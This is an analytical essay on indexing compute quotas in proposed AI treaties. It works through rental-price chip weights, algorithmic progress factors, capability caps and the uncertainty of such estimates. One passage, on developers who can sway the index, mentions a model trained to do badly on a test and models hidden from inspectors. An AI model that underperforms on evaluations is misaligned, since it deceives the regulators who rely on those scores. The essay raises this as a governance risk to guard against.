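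They would also have to agree on a starting point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four specify thresholds, and the level above which those four would ban training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that thousandfold difference is equivalent to more than six years of progress.

### A chip unit from rental prices

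A capability-adjusted compute unit could adjust for better chips, for better algorithms, or for neither if it measured capability directly. To adjust for chips, a statistical office would collect hourly rental prices for many types of AI chip and estimate

ln *r* = *a* + *b*₁ ln *S* + *b*₂ ln *M* + *b*₃ ln *N* + *d*ₜ

Here *r* is the rental price, *S* is peak operations per second, *M* is memory bandwidth, and *N* is the speed of the chip's connection to other chips, or interconnect. The time effect, *d*ₜ, absorbs general changes in rents. Each chip then gets a weight relative to an H100, whose characteristics have the subscript 0:

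*w* = (*S*/*S*₀)^*β*₁ × (*M*/*M*₀)^*β*₂ × (*N*/*N*₀)^*β*₃

Each *β* is the matching *b* divided by the sum of all three *b*s. The quota limits the total weight of the chips a state holds.

The division is needed because customers may pay less than twice as much for a chip that is twice as good. Suppose the three coefficients are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the division, a chip twice as good as an H100 in every respect would count as 1.74 H100s, so a state could gain capacity by replacing pairs of small chips with single large ones. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 0.8, gives exponents of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the chip then counts as two H100s.

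With these invented coefficients, and assuming equally fast interconnects, an H200 would count as 1.09 H100s because of its extra memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 has about a fifth more bandwidth than the H100, so it would count as 0.32 of an H100, compared with 0.15 by total processing performance alone.

Multiplying the characteristics creates a loophole, because a very fast chip with no interconnect would have a weight of zero, so the treaty would need a minimum value for each characteristic. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by using interconnect to define a cluster rather than to weight a chip. In their draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use memory and interconnect only for secondary checks, because they consider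 them too complex and variable for the main limit.

The statistical office would need data from real rental contracts, including discounts and contract lengths, as well as chip specifications confirmed by independent laboratories. It could run the regression before the quota took effect, and a technical committee could give each new chip a weight when it went on sale. But this unit adjusts only for hardware, so better algorithms would still let developers get more capability from the same quota.

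### A progress factor and a capability cap

An effective-compute unit adjusts for algorithms by dividing the quota by a published progress factor:

*Q*ₜ = *Q*₀ / *A*ₜ

*Q*₀ is the quota in the base year, and *A*ₜ is an estimate of how much the computation needed for a given capability has fallen since then. Every state uses the same factor, so national allowances still add up to the total.

AI companies already reason in similar terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic in which tripling both compute and efficiency gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold over the same period.

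Calculating the progress factor would require data on the training compute and test scores of many models, and preferably experiments in which researchers train the same model with and without a new technique. Erben and colleagues say that such experiments are prohibitively expensive at the frontier, and ask whether enforcement authorities could have dedicated resources for them. The treaty's technical body would publish the factor on fixed dates. The body would need its own computing budget, and staff whom no single government could dismiss.

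The remaining option is to cap the capability score itself:

θ ≤ θ(max) for every model

A cap on capability scores needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, because equally capable models get the same score even if one took much less computation to train. The spacing between scores, a weakness of capability scales, also doesn't matter, because testers only need to establish whether a model is above or below the limit.

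Spacing does matter for a rule about speed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to fit a trend for each company and proposes a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This threshold could provide a warning, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

A capability cap is not really a quota, because a state could run any number of copies of a permitted model. To limit the total, the treaty would still need to count compute. The cap would also need an international testing institute with secret questions, access to unreleased models and the power to stop their use.

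### A quota of 10^26 FLOP after two years

The effective-compute unit is the easiest to work through. Suppose a treaty allows a state to use 10^26 FLOP a year for training. Running 3,200 H100s all year would use up the quota, at the speed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes for them.

After two years, the technical body revises the quota to hold capability constant. The result depends on its estimate of annual progress:

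| Progress per year | Progress factor | Revised quota (FLOP) | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 800 |
| 3× | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 356 |
| 5× | 25 | 4 × 10^24 | 128 |

The lowest estimate leaves the state with about six times as much compute as the highest. Two governments could agree on the original quota and on how many chips each owns, but still disagree about whether the new limit should be 800 chips or 128.

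If the body assumes twofold progress and the true rate is fivefold, the state can use 6.25 times as much effective compute as the treaty intended. If the body assumes fivefold and the true rate is twofold, the state gets only 16 percent of the intended amount. Research estimates span a much wider range than these two rates. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval extended to fiftyfold a year, and at that rate the revised quota would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or little more than one H100 running all year.

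Waiting two years between revisions also lets the quota drift. With threefold progress a year, the original quota is worth 9 × 10^26 FLOP in base-year terms on the day before the revision. Revising every six months would limit this drift to a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for where the frontier will be at the end of each review period. A treaty could also allow for expected progress, but by lowering its limit, setting each six-month limit about 42 percent below the level that was right on the first day.

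Large training runs take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a limit could change in the middle of one. The treaty could fix each run's progress factor on the day the run begins, but developers would then have a reason to start long runs just before each revision.

An accurate index would eventually shrink the quota until it was too small for inspectors to enforce. In this example, the state's entire quota would fall to 16 H100s after 7.6 years at twofold annual progress, 4.8 years at threefold or 3.3 years at fivefold. That is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that a training run on 1,000 chips is already much harder to notice than one on 100,000. *The Closing Window* suggests that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could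 train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly because, if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor will shrink by the same factor, and ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous. A government can use an index to measure how fast this is happening, but not to stop it.

### What the operations must include

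The quota must also define an operation in a way that developers can't easily exploit. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the format used, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

Reusing an old model is a more serious way around the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training. A developer with a powerful model from before the treaty could therefore improve it while using little of the quota. Scher and colleagues respond by treating any further training of such a model as post-training, which they limit to 10^23 FLOP.

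Distillation and longer reasoning at run time can also make a model more capable than its count of training operations would suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Indexing answers only part of this criticism, because it can adjust a threshold for better training methods but can't make training compute a good measure of capability for models that get much of it from something else.

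### Usefulness and danger

Prices reflect what customers value, and a system can be dangerous without customers valuing it highly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A general capability score would be a poor indicator of this kind of danger.

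President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A treaty could also set a lower limit for biological models, but market prices can't show whether that limit should be a hundred or a thousand times lower.

A supporter of indexing could reply that the quota is meant for general-purpose models, whose usefulness and danger often have the same source. For example, a model that is better at finding software faults can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. This is a good defense of the effective-compute unit, which uses test scores rather than prices.

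Constant capability doesn't necessarily mean constant danger, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, a once-risky model may become less risky as society builds resilience and other AI systems help defend against it. If defenses improve, a quota could fall more slowly than algorithms progress without increasing the danger. Nobody has an index of defenses, so the parties would have to negotiate that part of the adjustment.

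### How permits change chip prices

A price index normally measures a market without changing it much, but a binding quota adds the cost of permits to the rents used to estimate the weights. Under Japan's limit, every car needed one permit, whereas a better chip would need more permits under a quality-adjusted quota.

Suppose an old chip rents for $1 an hour and a new one, which is three times as useful, rents for $3. The treaty counts the old chip as one unit and the new one as two instead of three, and the owner needs a permit for each unit. If permits cost $2 an hour, the rents rise to $3 and $7. The ratio between them falls from 3 to 2.33 because the permit costs reflect the wrong weight. A statistician who re-estimated the weights from these rents would therefore find the official weight of 2 almost right.

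If the official weight had been 3, the rents would have risen to $3 and $9, and their ratio would not have changed. The permits distort relative prices only when the weights are wrong, which is when the treaty body most needs accurate prices.

Open trading of permits would solve this problem fairly well, because the statistician would know what permits cost and could subtract $2 from one rent and $4 from the other to restore the original prices. Governments that forbid trade would have to rely on prices from before the quota. The effective-compute unit avoids the problem because test scores don't include the cost of permits, although the quota could still change how quickly developers find better algorithms.

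### Laboratories with secret methods

A national accountant can use an average because the accounts describe the whole economy, but a quota based on average progress is too loose for the leading laboratory. If the field improves threefold a year and one laboratory improves fivefold, then after two years each of that laboratory's operations is worth 2.8 times what the index assumes.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A laboratory that discovered a comparable method under a quota would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

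Inspectors might still notice the results. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing each model's performance with its reported training compute and investigating any that do unusually well for the compute reported. They want to catch developers who underreport their compute, but the comparison would also identify those with exceptional methods.

The treaty body could then give each laboratory its own progress factor. A laboratory that halved the computation it needed would lose half its quota, so it would have little reason to look for better algorithms. Supporters of a quota might welcome that, but the laboratory would also have a strong reason to hide its best model from the inspectors, whose estimate depends on seeing it.

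### Developers who can influence the index

A shop that gives a price collector a false figure can barely change a national index, and would gain little from changing it. But an AI index would depend heavily on a few large developers, all of whom would get a higher quota if measured progress were slower. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns. The developer could also leave its most efficient models out of the sample or exaggerate how much computation they took.

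Inspectors can check reported compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, or by applying the 6*ND* approximation to the model's parameters and training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. This is close enough to catch a gross lie but not to measure progress from a single pair of models. If both compute figures are wrong by a factor of two in opposite directions, a true threefold improvement could appear as anything from 0.75-fold to twelvefold. Honest errors would tend to cancel out in a large sample, but deliberate ones would not, because they would all point the same way.

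Companies have a commercial reason not to hide their models' abilities, because customers look at test scores and a company with low scores could lose sales. The technical body could also keep its test questions secret and run its own experiments with published algorithms. These safeguards may be enough for models on public sale, but they would do little about models that companies or governments keep for their own use.

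### Limits that apply before training

A price collector can examine a computer before recording its price, but a treaty body that capped capability would have to decide whether to allow a model before it existed.

It could ask the developer for a forecast. In the regression by Ho and colleagues, capability equals *k* ln *C* + *h*, where *C* is training compute and *h* is the contribution of algorithms. A developer could estimate *h* for its own methods by training small models. The largest permitted run would then be

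*C*(max) = exp((θ(max) − *h*) / *k*)

Small errors in the forecast become large errors in compute, because *k* is small. With Ho and colleagues' average of 0.168, an error of 0.1 in predicted capability changes the permitted compute by a factor of 1.8. If the forecast had a standard error of 0.1, a developer who wanted to be 95 percent sure of staying under the cap would have to stop at about 38 percent of *C*(max). This assumes that the relation found in small models holds in large ones, which is doubtful for methods whose benefits depend on scale.

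Al Ramiah and colleagues offer a better division of work, using tests of existing models to set a compute limit for future ones. Inspectors can then enforce the limit before training begins. However, the limit lags behind progress. If the newest models tested finished training nine months ago and progress is threefold a year, the limit is 2.3 times too high. The technical body could extrapolate the trend to cover those months, but the extrapolation would miss any sudden advance.

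Models can also improve after inspectors have tested them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that current post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 30-fold gain equals about three years of algorithmic progress. The article suggests setting the threshold lower to allow for these gains.

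### When a small error matters

Overestimating a deflator usually does about as much damage as underestimating it, so a statistician can aim for the middle estimate. But near a dangerous level of capability, a quota that is slightly too strict delays useful models, while one that is slightly too loose might let someone train a catastrophic model.

Suppose the drafters think there is an 80 percent chance that progress is between twofold and fivefold a year, with the uncertainty following a bell curve in logs. The middle estimate is about 3.2-fold, which reduces a quota of 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 after two years. To be 95 percent confident that the quota doesn't permit more capability than before, they would have to assume 5.7-fold progress and reduce the quota to 3.1 × 10^24.

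How much confidence they should want depends on the two kinds of harm. If harm grows in proportion to the error in logs, the best level of confidence is

*p* = *H* / (*H* + *K*)

Here *H* is the harm from a limit that is too loose by a given factor, and *K* is the loss from one that is too strict by the same factor. Setting *p* at 95 percent makes sense if *H* is 19 times *K*. Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about that ratio, even if they accept the same statistics. The technical body could act more like a statistical office than a regulator, publishing the whole range of estimates and leaving the choice of *p* to the treaty's parties.

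An error in the estimated rate of progress compounds, while an error in the starting quota stays the same size. The starting quota probably matters more in the first few years, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is and the proposed bans already differ by a factor of a thousand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for stopping well short. But a disagreement over whether progress is twofold or fivefold a year grows to a factor of 6 after two years, nearly 100 after five and 1,000 after seven and a half.

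### Simpler rules

Because every index is so uncertain, a treaty might work nearly as well without one. The table shows how much effective compute four simple rules would permit after five years at different rates of progress. A value of 1 is the amount the treaty was originally meant to permit.

| Rule | 2× a year | 3× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 32 | 243 | 3,125 |
| Quota set at a tenth of the intended level, then fixed | 3.2 | 24 | 313 |
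| Quota cut by two-thirds every year | 0.13 | 1 | 13 |
| Quota set at a tenth, then cut by two-thirds every year | 0.013 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

A safety margin delays the drift but doesn't stop it. A tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years if progress is twofold a year, 2.1 years if it is threefold and 1.4 years if it is fivefold. A schedule of cuts lasts longer and is easy to plan for, because everyone knows the limits in advance. Combining the two comes close to the intended limit even at fivefold progress. But if progress is only twofold, the state gets about 1 percent of the compute it could safely have used.

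A schedule also lets cuts go ahead when governments disagree, because they happen unless the parties agree to stop them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, an emergency cut lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus, so either the United States or China could restore the looser limit by withholding its approval. A schedule may therefore do more to keep a quota effective than a better estimate of progress would.

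The parties could still correct the schedule at fixed intervals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline. The parties could reset the treaty's fixed chip weights at the same reviews.

Relative limits are also simple, but they work better for identifying the leading models than for banning training runs. One option that Erben and colleagues discuss is a threshold a tenth as large as the largest known training run. They estimate that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the threshold would rise about twentyfold in two years, and with threefold algorithmic progress a year it would represent about 180 times as much effective compute. As a ban, it would be self-defeating, because the largest legal run would be a tenth of the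 previous largest, and each revision would cut the limit tenfold again.

A limit could instead aim for a minimum warning time. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes holding AI two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, partly because the estimate could be wrong and the real warning time might be only one year. An authority could lengthen the time by restricting chips or by withdrawing the most capable models. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authority would tighten one or both restrictions.

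In its simplest form, the warning time is the computation needed to reach a dangerous capability divided by the computation a violator could perform in a year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third, a warning time of three years falls to one unless the authority also cuts what a violator could perform in a year to a third. Holding the warning time constant is closer to the purpose of a quota than fixing a number of operations. But the authority would still have to estimate algorithmic progress and know how much computation a dangerous model takes.
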